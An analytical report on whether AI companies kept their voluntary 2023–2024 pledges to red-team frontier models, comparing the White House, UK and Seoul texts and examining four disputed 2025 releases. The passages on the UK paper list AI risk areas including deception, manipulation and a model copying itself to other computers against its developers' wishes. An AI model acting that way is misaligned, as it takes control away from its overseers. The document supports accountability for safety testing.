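# Whether AI developers kept their voluntary pledges to red-team models before release

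## What the companies promised, and to whom

Red teaming is the practice of attacking or probing an AI model or system to find harmful capabilities, unsafe behaviour or weak safeguards. In 2023 and 2024, leading AI companies told governments that they would red-team their most advanced models, using their own staff and outsiders. They promised this first to the White House, in July 2023, and again to the governments of the United Kingdom and South Korea, at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies have agreed to the American text and twenty to the Seoul text. Ten have agreed to both, so 26 companies have made the promise at least once.

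Both pledges are voluntary, and their wording differs. In October 2023 the UK government published a third document that describes red teaming in far more detail than either pledge, but it only lists possible practices, and no company signed it. What counts as breaking a pledge therefore depends on which text a company agreed to and on a few phrases in that text.

### Red teaming and system cards

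The law firm WilmerHale, in *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023), described red teaming as simulating security attacks or misuse so that a company can learn how to prevent them. The UK government, in *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), contrasted it with model evaluations such as benchmarks, which give quantitative results that other testers can easily replicate. A red teamer takes an adversary's point of view and looks for ways to compromise or misuse the system.

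Red teaming and dangerous-capability evaluations overlap in practice. A dangerous-capability evaluation is a structured test of whether a model can do something harmful, such as help build a weapon, and it may not involve red teaming. A developer that reports only how many virology questions its model answered correctly has run such an evaluation but has not shown that anyone red-teamed the model.

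In internal red teaming, the developer's own staff test the model. For example, a safety team might spend the weeks before a launch trying to get an unreleased chatbot to give usable instructions for a nerve agent. External red teaming is done by people outside the developer, such as contracted experts, independent evaluators or government institutes. In one unusually public example, the White House announced in May 2023 that Anthropic, Google, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and Stability AI would take part in a public evaluation of AI systems at DEF CON 31, a hacker convention, according to the Benton Institute's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New Actions to Promote Responsible AI Innovation*. More often, a developer privately gives a small outside group early access to a model.

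Outsiders learn about most of this work from the system card (some companies call it a model card), the developer's public report on a model's capabilities, limits and safety tests. The UK government noted that such reports had accompanied several recent major releases by October 2023. Because developers write these reports themselves, they are evidence of what a company says it did. When a card is missing or thin, readers cannot tell whether the testing was poor or only the reporting.

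### The White House commitments

On 21 July 2023 President Biden convened seven companies at the White House: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* lists the eight commitments they made.

Commitment 1 is the red-teaming pledge. Under its heading, which covers "internal and external red-teaming of models or systems", the companies promise to develop a "multi-faceted, specialized, and detailed red-teaming regime, including drawing on independent domain experts". The regime is for "all major public releases of new models within scope". In designing it, the companies will give "significant attention" to five areas:

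- biological, chemical and radiological risks, such as the ways a system could make it easier to develop, acquire or use a weapon;
- cyber capabilities, such as help with finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, with the reminder that these also have defensive uses;
- what a model can do when it works with other systems and uses tools, up to controlling physical equipment;
- the capacity of a model to copy itself;
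- societal risks, such as bias and discrimination.

The pledge covers "all major public releases", so a company cannot skip an important launch if the model is within scope, but the White House did not define "major". The five areas are part of the regime's design, so a company could argue that it must address each of them in its general testing programme but need not test every model for every one. The wording on independent experts sets no minimum number of experts, minimum testing time or terms of access, and the text does not explain what makes an expert independent. A company could arguably comply by having one outside chemist test a model for an afternoon.

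The companies also promised, at the end of commitment 1, to disclose their "red-teaming and safety procedures" in transparency reports. In commitment 6, they promised to publish these reports for every significant new public release within scope. Each report should include the safety evaluations the company conducted, the model's significant limitations, its effects on societal risks such as bias, and "the results of adversarial testing conducted to evaluate the model's fitness for deployment", which means the results of red teaming. A company that describes its method but omits what the testers found has therefore met commitment 1 but not commitment 6. The one exception is that companies may withhold evaluations in areas such as dangerous capabilities where publishing them would be irresponsible.

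Two other commitments also mention red teaming. In commitment 2, the companies agree to establish or join a forum for shared standards, including future standards on red teaming. In commitment 4, they acknowledge that weaknesses may remain "even after robust red-teaming" and promise bounties, contests or prizes for outsiders who report them.

Commitment 1 does not specify timing, so it does not require a company to finish, or even begin, red teaming before releasing a model to the public. The timing comes from the documents around it. In the preamble, the White House describes a duty to make sure that products are "safe before introducing them to the public", which it says means testing them, subjecting them to external testing and making the results public. The fact sheet issued the same day, which AGORA archives as *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023),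 is more direct. It describes internal and external security testing, done partly by independent experts, "before their release".

Anyone who accuses a company of testing too late is relying on the fact sheet and the preamble, and should cite them. The company could object that the White House wrote both, and that only the numbered commitments are the pledge. That objection is weak, because testing for "fitness for deployment", in the words of commitment 6, makes little sense after deployment, and because the companies accepted the commitments at an event where the White House was publicly describing them as a promise to test first.

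#### The September version, and Apple

Eight more companies joined on 12 September 2023: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. They agreed to a revised text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*. The White House kept most of the wording of the red-teaming pledge but made several changes that weaken it or adapt it to different kinds of company.

The five risk areas now apply only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case", so a company whose model only generates images could reasonably leave out tests for self-replication. A new phrase makes red teaming subject to privacy laws, regulations and "contractual obligations". The introduction now also recognises that AI companies have different responsibilities depending on their role, which suits firms that build products on other developers' models.

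The scope changed too. The July commitments that mentioned particular models applied only to generative models more powerful overall than the current industry frontier, such as GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and DALL-E 2. In September, the threshold became the most advanced model of the company making the commitment. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), a study of the signatories' conduct, also records this change. The change has left room for dispute over which releases the pledge covers.

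The September text has no preamble, so it omits the duty to test a product before introducing it to the public. The promise of testing "before their release" appears in the accompanying fact sheet, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The argument about when these eight companies promised to test depends on that fact sheet and on commitment 6.

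Apple became the sixteenth signatory on 26 July 2024. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024) mentions Apple in a single sentence, which does not specify whether the company accepted the July or the September wording. The September wording is more likely because it was the later of the two, but that is a guess.

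#### Legal status

The companies made these promises to the executive branch of the US government, which had consulted twenty other governments on them, including Australia and the United Kingdom. The commitments are voluntary and apply alongside existing law. The companies intend them to last until regulations on substantially the same issues come into force. That time limit matters now because some such laws exist. The White House described the commitments in July as "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations" and in September as a bridge to government action.

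The text includes no penalty for a company that breaks its commitments and no procedure for checking whether it has. The Associated Press (2023) noted at the time that some of the commitments called for third-party oversight without specifying who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

### The UK's list of practices

In September 2023, as the UK government prepared to host the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November, Technology Secretary Michelle Donelan asked leading developers to publish their safety policies. *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses* (2023), a commentary from MIRI, a research institute concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, lists the seven companies that received the request: Amazon, Anthropic, DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The same seven had gone to the White House in July,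 though the UK request went to Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind.

The government wanted each policy to address nine areas:

1. responsible capability scaling, meaning risk thresholds that a company sets in advance and measures tied to each;
2. model evaluations and red teaming;
3. model reporting and information sharing;
4. security controls, including the protection of model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model;
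5. a reporting structure for vulnerabilities;
6. identifiers of AI-generated material;
7. research on the risks of AI;
8. preventing and monitoring misuse;
9. controls and audits of training data.

Six companies published their safety policies on 27 October, according to the UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*. The government's collection also includes a policy from Inflection. On the same day, the government published its own paper, *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, to help readers interpret and compare the companies' policies. Six of the paper's nine headings, including red teaming, correspond to commitments many of the companies had already made in July.

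The UK government describes its paper as a potential menu of practices for a very small number of companies at the cutting edge, and states that it "should not be read as government policy that must be enacted". It adds that some of the practices may prove technically infeasible or undesirable. A company that ignores one has broken no promise to the UK government unless it separately said it would follow that practice. The paper is useful as a standard for judging the pledges because it fills in much of what the White House left open.

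Its chapter on model evaluations and red teaming has four groups of practices. The first covers what to test for, including dangerous capabilities such as offensive cyber skills, deception and manipulation, and help with biological, chemical or radiological weapons. It also covers lack of controllability (a model using its abilities in ways that neither its users nor its developers want, such as copying itself to other computers), societal harms, and the security of the system itself. The five White House areas do not include deception. The government also wanted companies to have a process for acting on the results.

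On timing the paper is much fuller than commitment 1. It recommends testing at several stages of a model's life:

- before training, on earlier or similar models, to see how worrying properties grow with size;
- during training and fine-tuning (further training that adjusts a model's behaviour), to inform a decision to pause or adjust the run;
- after training and before deployment, extensively, in proportion to the risk;
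- after deployment, at regular intervals and especially after a major update.

The practices on external evaluators are the most demanding. The government wanted outsiders to evaluate models especially before deployment, when their findings can inform irreversible decisions. Under these practices, evaluators should be independent, with as few conflicts of interest as practical, and have expertise in both the subject matter and AI. They should have enough time to test, with more for models that are riskier or harder to evaluate. They should be able to fine-tune the model securely and examine versions without safety mitigations, which show what a user could do after getting round the safeguards. Where possible, they should also be able to study every component of the deployed system, such as moderation filters and plug-ins, because without access to these defences a red team cannot find all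 their flaws. Companies should let evaluators share and discuss their results, within limits for proprietary or hazardous information.

As these recommendations show, the phrase "independent domain experts" leaves much unspecified. One company could give a government institute weeks with a version without safeguards, another could give a contractor a short trial of the finished product, and both could truthfully say that outsiders had red-teamed their model.

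The last group of practices asks companies to support the science of evaluation. The paper acknowledges that there are no accepted methods yet for evaluating many important properties of models, and that nobody knows how well current methods predict behaviour. Elsewhere the government suggests that companies publish summary results of dangerous-capability evaluations but withhold the detailed techniques for eliciting those capabilities. This gives some idea of what the White House exception for results that a company cannot responsibly disclose could cover.

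### The Bletchley statement on government testing

At the summit, on 2 November 2023, the United Kingdom, as chair, issued a two-page statement on testing by governments. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries and the European Union as participants, along with Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI.

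These participants recognised the importance of governments and developers working together to test the next generation of models against "critical national security, safety and societal risks", and acknowledged that developers have a responsibility to devise and conduct safety testing. Governments recognised that they have an increasing role in "seeing that external evaluations are undertaken" for frontier models developed in their countries, both before and after deployment. The UK announced its AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute, or UK AISI) as its contribution. The institute's first milestone was to have an evaluation process ready in time for the models due in 2024.

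Prime Minister Rishi Sunak described the outcome in stronger terms. In the UK government's *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), he spoke of a "landmark agreement" to work together on testing new models before they are released, and welcomed the companies' agreement to deepen the UK's privileged access. The statement, a chair's summary of what participants recognised and hoped to do, contains no such undertaking from any company. It does not use the term "red teaming" or require developers to hand over a model by a given date or wait for test results. A company that released a model without letting a government test it first would have gone against the spirit of the meeting and Sunak's account of it, but it would be hard to show that the company had breached the statement's text.

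### The Seoul commitments

The UK and South Korean governments announced the companies' second joint pledge, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, on 21 May 2024, the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit. Nine of the sixteen original signatories had already agreed to the White House text: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The other seven were G42, Mistral AI, Naver, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu.ai.

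On 7 February 2025, shortly before the follow-up summit in Paris, the UK government added four companies to its list. MLex (2025), a news service that covers regulation, identified them as Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, also reports four additions to the original sixteen.

The Seoul list is more international than the White House one. Zhipu.ai, MiniMax and 01.AI are Chinese, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute are from the United Arab Emirates, and Mistral AI is French. xAI signed at Seoul but never signed the White House text. Adobe, Apple, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI agreed only to the White House commitments. The Chinese developer DeepSeek appears on neither list.

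AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text. After an opening passage, paragraphs I to VIII set out what the companies will do about risk assessment, thresholds, mitigation, governance and transparency. The main new requirement is that each company publish a safety framework focused on severe risks in time for the summit in France. A safety framework is a policy on which risks a company tests for, at what thresholds it acts, and how.

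Red teaming appears in the opening passage, not in any of those eight paragraphs. There the companies "affirm their commitment to implement current best practices related to frontier AI safety". The first practice listed is "internal and external red-teaming" of frontier models and systems for "severe and novel threats". The others match the remaining White House commitments one by one and in the same order, from information sharing to helping with the world's greatest challenges. In effect, the Seoul signatories adopted the headings of the White House text without the paragraphs beneath them, leaving out the five risk areas, the independent domain experts and the publication of adversarial-testing results.

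In paragraph VII, the companies promise public transparency about how they implement paragraphs I to VI, except where disclosure would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit to society. This promise does not cover red teaming, which appears outside those paragraphs. The opening passage does include public reporting of a model's "capabilities, limitations, and domains of appropriate and inappropriate use", but a company could report on these at length without mentioning what its red team found. Because the companies promise to follow "current best practices", the commitment can also become stricter or looser as industry practice changes.

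The numbered paragraphs cover testing as part of risk assessment. In paragraph I, the companies agree to assess risks across the life of a model, "including before deploying that model or system". This wording is clearer about timing than anything in the White House's commitment 1, but it applies to the assessment as a whole, which a company could complete without any red teaming. Under the same paragraph, assessments should consider the results of internal and external evaluations "as appropriate", such as those by independent evaluators and home governments. In paragraph VIII, the companies agree to explain "how, if at all" governments, academics, civil society and the public take part in assessing the risks.

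A company could satisfy paragraph VIII by explaining that no outsider had been involved. That explanation would not satisfy the opening passage, which promises external red teaming without the qualifiers "as appropriate" or "if at all". The two can be reconciled if a company must have outsiders attack its frontier models but may decide how much weight to give their findings in its formal risk assessment. A company with little external testing to show will prefer to cite the numbered paragraphs, but these do not override the opening promise.

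These promises apply only to frontier AI, which the signatories define as highly capable general-purpose models or systems that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". The UK paper uses nearly the same definition.

The commitments are voluntary, as their text states, with no penalty and no designated inspector. Several people whom the governments invited to comment made this point in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio welcomed the pledge but added that it would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures". Ben Garfinkel, director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, expected the commitments to help the public judge whether individual companies were doing enough for safety.

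### Six questions to ask of a release

Judging a particular release requires answering six questions: whether the pledge covered the model, whether testing came before release, whether the developer's own staff red-teamed the model, whether outsiders did, whether the testing included the risks named in the pledge, and whether the company published the results.

The first question is whether a pledge covers the model. If it does not, the company has no obligation under that pledge and the other questions do not matter. On those other questions, the same conduct can keep one pledge and break another. If OpenAI released a model within scope and withheld the results of its adversarial testing, it would fall short of the White House commitments. xAI signed only the Seoul commitments, so it would break no specific promise by withholding the same results, however poor the practice. The table lists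 each text's terms on each point.

| | White House commitments | UK paper on emerging processes | Seoul commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 21 July 2023; revised text 12 September 2023 | 27 October 2023 | 21 May 2024 |
| Companies | 7, then 8 more, then Apple: 16 | No signatories; seven companies received a request for policies | 16, then 4 more: 20 |
| Legal status | Voluntary, until regulation on the same issues | Menu of possible practices | Voluntary |
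| 1. Was the model covered? | July: if more powerful than the industry frontier. September: if more powerful than the company's own best model | If it matches or exceeds today's most advanced models | If it matches or exceeds the most advanced models |
| 2. Did testing come first? | No timing in commitment 1; "before their release" in the fact sheets | Before deployment, and also before, during and after training | Risk assessment before deployment; no timing for red teaming itself |
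| 3. Did staff red-team it? | Promised | Recommended | Promised |
| 4. Did outsiders red-team it? | Promised, with independent domain experts; no terms of access | Recommended, with detail on independence, time and access | Promised in the opening passage; external evaluation "as appropriate" in paragraph I |
| 5. Were the named risks covered? | Five areas; from September, where relevant to the model | Dangerous capabilities, controllability, societal harms, system security | "Severe and novel threats", with no list |
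| 6. Were results published? | Procedures (commitment 1) and adversarial-testing results (commitment 6) | Summary results in public, hazardous detail withheld | Capabilities and limitations; no promise to publish red-teaming results |

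## Deciding which releases were covered and whether testing came first

The White House and Seoul commitments both define which releases they cover by comparing a new model with existing ones. They use different existing models for the comparison, so one pledge can cover a release that the other doesn't.

### Which models each text covers

The July 2023 red-teaming pledge covered "new models within scope", which limited it to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), described the commitments as applying only to the next generation of generative models. Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, a post on the Centre for the Governance of AI's blog, also called the explicit focus on frontier models notable.

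The clause is less clear about what happens as the industry advances, because "current" has two possible meanings. If it means July 2023, the threshold stays at GPT-4 and its contemporaries, and the pledge covers almost every large model released since. If it means the day of each release, the threshold rises whenever any company releases a stronger model, and the pledge covers only models that beat the strongest one already released. The text gives some support to the fixed threshold, since the White House named particular models that were on the market at the time. The moving threshold is the more natural reading because it fits the word "frontier" better and avoids the odd result that the pledge would eventually cover small, cheap models that outperform GPT-4. Still, anyone who accuses a company of breaking the July pledge should say which reading they are using.

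For the eight companies that joined in September 2023, the bar is the most advanced model "produced by the company making the commitment", so rivals' models are irrelevant. In July, only "released" models counted towards the bar. Because "produced" can also include unreleased models, a company that keeps its strongest model in-house and sells a weaker one could argue that the weaker one is out of scope.

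The Seoul text, as reproduced by AGORA, covers models that "match or exceed" the most advanced models, so a tie is enough. The plural "models" also suggests a leading group, so a release might qualify by keeping up with that group without beating its best member. But the Seoul text covers only general-purpose AI, which excludes models that only generate images. The July text covers image generators, and DALL-E 2 is one of its examples.

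Suppose everyone agreed on a single measure of overall capability. A company's last model scores 60 on it, its new model scores 70, and a rival's model, already on sale, scores 75. GPT-4 and the other models of July 2023 score 40 at most.

| Text | What the new model (70) has to beat or match | Is it in scope? |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023, moving bar | Beat the best released model (75) | No |
| July 2023, fixed bar | Beat the models of July 2023 (40) | Yes |
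| September 2023 | Beat the company's own best model (60) | Yes |
| Seoul | Match the most advanced models (75) | No on a strict reading; arguable if 70 counts as keeping up with the leaders |

The answer therefore depends on who made the model. Cohere, which accepted the September text, has promised the White House that it will red-team a model like this one, but Google, which accepted the July text, has probably promised nothing for such a release. In this respect, the companies that joined later took on the wider duty, though several of them were well behind the leaders.

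When a company that already has the industry's best model releases a cheaper, weaker one, the September and Seoul texts don't cover the release. The July text covers it only if the threshold is fixed at the 2023 level. OpenAI made roughly this argument for GPT-4.1.

There is no agreed measure of overall capability, and none of the texts specifies a benchmark or an arbiter. The word "overall" rules out a model that leads only in programming, for example, but leaves open how to weigh one skill against another. The best evidence is often what the company claimed at launch, because a developer that advertised a model as the most capable in the world cannot easily say later that it was below the frontier.

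### Putting the events in order

To find out whether testing came first, an outsider needs to establish four things:

- when people outside the company could first use the model;
- when the company first published a system card, and when it revised it;
- when the testing took place;
- which checkpoint, or saved version of the model, the testers used.

The date of public access is usually the easiest to find, because companies announce launches and reporters cover them. It should be the first date members of the public could use the model, even if the company later announces a "final" version.

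Card dates need more care because cards can change after publication. Google published a short card for Gemini 2.5 Pro on 16 April 2025 and expanded it on 28 April, so the later version includes details that Google did not disclose at first. Archived copies of the page show the original. A card's printed date can also differ from the date it became public. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is dated 20 August 2025, yet TIME reported at the end of that month that xAI had still not released a safety report for Grok 4. Either TIME missed the card or xAI posted it after the printed date.

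Testing dates are the hardest to find, because companies often write only that they tested a model "prior to" its release. Publishing the results on the day of release is the simplest proof that testing came first, since the tests must already have taken place. If the results come out three weeks later, testing may still have come first, but readers have to take the company's word for it.

Neither pledge sets a deadline for the card. In the preamble to the July text, the White House listed publishing results as part of ensuring that products are safe before release, which supports the view that the card should be ready at launch. The Seoul text has no comparable passage. A critic can fairly call a card late by the standard of what companies usually do, but a claim that lateness alone broke a pledge depends on this reading of the July preamble.

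#### When the tested checkpoint differs from the released one

Developers keep training a model while testers work on it, so the version that testers attacked may differ from the one that customers receive. OpenAI acknowledged such a gap in its *o3-mini System Card*, which covers a small model trained to reason at length before answering. Red teaming and two persuasion evaluations with human participants were done on a "near-final" checkpoint. OpenAI then made what it called small incremental improvements in post-training, the later stage of training that shapes a model's behaviour, and released the result. It ran all the other evaluations on the final model and judged that the conclusions from the earlier checkpoint still held.

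OpenAI did not repeat the tests that need people. An automated benchmark can be rerun overnight, but a red-teaming exercise takes far longer to organise, so other developers probably face the same pressure to reuse older results. OpenAI's decision may well have been sound, since the underlying model was the same. But OpenAI made that judgement itself, and outsiders cannot repeat the comparison from the card.

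Small changes to a model or its system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives it, can change how it behaves. Kevin Bankston, an AI governance adviser at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, has warned that fine-tuned versions of a model can behave very differently from the original. xAI found that adding its refusal policy to Grok 4's system prompt greatly reduced the rate at which the model answered harmful requests. Test results with one system prompt are therefore a poor guide to how the same model will behave with another.

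The pledges do not mention checkpoints. At Seoul, the companies promised to assess a model's risks "before deploying that model or system", and the word "that" implies that the assessed model should match the deployed one in every way that affects risk. A company that tests a near-final checkpoint, makes minor changes and explains why its results still apply has a good case that it kept this promise. If it does not say which version it tested, outsiders cannot tell whether it did.

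### Previews, internal models and releases held back

The White House pledge ties its duties to a "major public release" and the Seoul pledge to "deploying" a model, but neither defines its term. Companies often release models in stages, under labels such as "experimental", "preview" and "general availability", and can choose which stage to treat as the real release.

Once anyone can use a model, its developer should publish a complete report even if the release is labelled a preview, because the risks depend on what people can do with the model and not on its label. It is reasonable to ask for less while only a few hundred outsiders have early access. They may find faults that the company's own staff missed, and demanding a complete report at that point could discourage the company from giving them access. A company can also publish on time for a preview. OpenAI (2025) released GPT-4.5 as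 a "research preview" with a system card dated 27 February 2025, in which it said it had carried out extensive safety evaluations before deployment.

Access for paying customers or selected organisations is harder to classify as public or private. A subscription that anyone can buy is public in the ordinary sense, but a trial with a handful of partner firms probably is not. A critic has to argue the cases in between from the number of users and the conditions of access.

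The White House pledge concerns public releases, so it does not cover a model kept inside the company. The Seoul commitments are broader, because signatories promised to assess risks throughout a model's life, including before and during training "as appropriate". A company whose staff use a powerful model every day for research or programming could argue that it has not deployed the model. The Seoul text does not settle whether it has, but some duties clearly begin before any customer has access.

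The Seoul text also covers releases that a company delays or cancels after testing. Signatories agreed to deploy a model only if they judge the remaining risks to be below thresholds set in advance, and in extreme cases not to develop or deploy it at all. A company that tests a model, finds a serious problem and shelves the release has therefore kept its promise. The White House text does not require it to publish a report, because it has made no public release. Under the Seoul text, it must give some public explanation of how it applied its thresholds, subject to the exceptions in paragraph VII.

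A withheld release can be the best evidence that testing came first, because it shows that the results affected the release decision before it was final. But a company can also delay a launch because the model is too expensive to run or performs worse than a competitor's, and then cite safety. The delay counts as evidence only if the company says what it found in testing, when it found it and which risk led to the decision. If the company later releases a modified version under the same name, the results from the withheld version may no longer apply.

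### Four disputed releases of 2025

A missing or late system card can mean that the company did not test the model, that it tested the model but did not publish in time, or that the pledge did not cover the release. More than one of these can be true of the same release. Critics of AI companies often treat a missing card as proof that nobody tested the model, but none of the four disputes below has produced good evidence that a company did no testing at all.

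| Release | Public access | First system card | Best-supported finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep research (OpenAI) | Early February 2025 | 25 February 2025 | Testing before release, late publication |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 25 March 2025 | 16 April 2025 | Some testing before release on Google's account, late publication |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 14 April 2025 | None | Probably outside the pledges; extent of testing unknown |
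| Grok 4 (xAI) | 9 July 2025 | Dated 20 August 2025 | Some testing on an adviser's account, late publication |

#### Deep research

Deep research is an OpenAI tool that searches the internet in many steps and writes up what it finds. OpenAI released it in February 2025 and published its safety report 22 days later, according to TIME. OpenAI's *Deep research System Card* (2025) describes external red teaming and other safety work that the company says it did before releasing the tool to subscribers on its Pro plan.

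Some evidence from outside OpenAI supports this. ControlPlane, a security consultancy, states that one of its staff, Torin van den Bulk, tested deep research as an external red teamer. Across the four OpenAI products he worked on, testing began with live access to checkpoints and continued as safeguards changed in response to testers' findings. ControlPlane describes this kind of work as taking place before deployment, but it gives no dates and has a commercial interest in advertising its part. Its account makes it unlikely that OpenAI skipped external red teaming but does not show how much was complete on launch day.

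The Seoul commitments cover systems as well as models, so arguing that deep research was a new product and not a new model would have been a weak defence for OpenAI. The tool also ran on an early version of o3, OpenAI's next major reasoning model, adapted for web browsing. OpenAI released o3 itself on 16 April, with a safety report, as Kahn and Nolan (2025) reported in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*. Some customers had therefore been using a version of o3 for about ten weeks before the model's own report appeared. Any check of whether OpenAI tested o3 before the public could use it has to start with the deep research card, because the public first got access to o3 through that tool.

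#### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the letter from British parliamentarians

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and said that it led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". That claim makes it difficult to place the model below the frontier. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, concluded that the White House commitments almost certainly covered it, and Google does not appear to have argued otherwise. The dispute was about what Google published and when:

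- **25 March:** Google released the model as "experimental", without a system card. Within days it had extended access to all its free users, who number in the hundreds of millions.
- **2 April:** A spokesperson told Fortune that Google had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming".
- **3 April:** Tulsee Doshi, head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that there was no card because the release was experimental. She said that Google had already run safety tests and would publish them when the model went into full production.
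- **16 April:** Google published a first card, 22 days after release. It was six pages long by Fortune's count and eight by TIME's.
- **28 April:** Google added a 17-page document with details of specific evaluations and a mention of "third-party external testers", whom it did not name.
- **Late June:** Google published a longer technical report.

By this point nobody outside Google could say whether a government had tested the model. Google had declined to answer Fortune's direct questions about this in April. In its briefing *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI, found no answer in any of the reports up to June.

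On 29 August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians wrote to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) now lists 63 signatories. The parliamentarians accused the company of failing to honour the Seoul commitments, above all paragraph VIII, in which companies promise to explain how outsiders such as governments take part in assessing risks. They rejected the "experimental" label, arguing that a model is deployed once anyone on the internet can use it. They asked Google to adopt that definition, commit to a timetable for future safety reports, and say who outside the company tested each model and when.

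In April, Google had already called the suggestion that it had reneged on its commitments "inaccurate". *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Google replied to the letter by saying it was fulfilling its public commitments and that its models go through rigorous checks, "including by U.K. AISI and other third-party testers". Google did not say in that reply when UK AISI had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it told TIME that it had shared the model with the institute only after the release on 25 March. It also named three other outside testers, Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis.

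The charge of late publication is well founded. Google had made the model available to all its free users, so the claim that this was a limited experiment is unconvincing. PauseAI's briefing slightly overstates the delay by calling 22 days "almost a month", but this does not affect the argument.

It is less clear whether Google broke paragraph VIII. For five months it would not say whether the British government had tested one of the most capable models in the world, which is the kind of information the paragraph describes. Google's best defence is that paragraph VIII sets no deadline and does not clearly require a separate explanation for each model. On that reading, a general account of how it works with governments would be enough, and its August answer was slow but sufficient. The signatories asked Google to define deployment and commit to a timetable, which shows that the text has these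 gaps. Even so, Google's conduct is hard to reconcile with the paragraph's purpose, because a promise of transparency has little value if a company can wait until 60 parliamentarians complain.

PauseAI accused Google only of violating the spirit of paragraph I, which requires a risk assessment before deployment. Google says it carried out internal tests in time. UK AISI's findings could not have influenced the decision to release the model on 25 March, but paragraph I asks companies to consider external evaluations only "as appropriate". Bankston offered two explanations for the lack of detail in the first model card. Google might not have finished its safety testing before release, or it might have adopted a policy of withholding results until a model reached all users. Doshi's statement fits the second explanation, but Google has not published test dates that would rule out the first.

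Google also said in April that it would publish its fuller safety report once per "model family". If it applies that policy strictly, it could release a later variant based on tests of an earlier one. Bankston's warning about fine-tuned versions was a response to this plan.

#### GPT-4.1

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025 without a system card. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" and so would not get a system card of its own (*OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report*, 2025). OpenAI was saying that it owed no report, whereas Google had asked for more time.

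According to Kahn and Nolan, OpenAI said GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model because its reasoning models, such as o3 and o4-mini, beat it on many benchmarks. This argument fits the July 2023 text poorly, because that text compares a new model with models already released, and OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini two days after GPT-4.1. OpenAI could have cited Gemini 2.5 Pro instead, which had been public for almost three weeks. If Gemini 2.5 Pro was as strong as Google claimed, GPT-4.1 was below the industry frontier on the day of its release.

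If the bar in the July text rises as models improve, OpenAI was probably right that the text did not cover GPT-4.1. The Seoul text probably did not cover it either, unless a model somewhat behind the best still counts as matching "the most advanced models". If the July bar stays where it was in 2023, OpenAI was wrong. It advertised GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, itself a successor to GPT-4, so the new model would easily clear that bar. The September text would not have helped OpenAI's critics, because OpenAI never agreed to it and had stronger models of its own.

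GPT-4.1 fell outside the pledge, but that does not show whether it was safe to release. Kahn and Nolan pointed out that OpenAI had found certain risks when it evaluated GPT-4o and judged them to be below the level that would prevent release. GPT-4.1 was more capable, and without a report nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether its risks had crossed that level. OpenAI's statement concerned only the system card, so it is not evidence that OpenAI skipped testing or that anyone red-teamed the model.

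OpenAI also appears to decide the exemption case by case rather than follow a fixed rule about weaker models. In July 2026 it published the *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) for two voice models, one of which was to become the default for free users. OpenAI introduced them as models that make conversation more natural, a much more modest claim than leading the industry.

#### Grok 4

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, launched Grok 4 on 9 July 2025. Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (2025) reported Musk's claim that it was "better than Ph.D. level" in everything. xAI later wrote in the model card that Grok 4 had achieved new state-of-the-art results on difficult academic and industry benchmarks. On its maker's own description, the model was within the scope of the Seoul commitments, the only one of the two pledges that xAI has signed.

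xAI did not publish a system card when it released Grok 4. A week later, it had not answered questions about whether one existed, according to *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports* (Nolan, 2025). Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called the lack of reporting "reckless" and wondered which evaluations xAI had run and whether it had run them properly. Futurism's *Ring The Alarm* quoted Boaz Barak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who called xAI's conduct "completely irresponsible" and complained that there was no information about any safety or dangerous-capability evaluations. Both men worked for competitors, as Barak acknowledged, but anyone could easily verify that xAI had not published a card.

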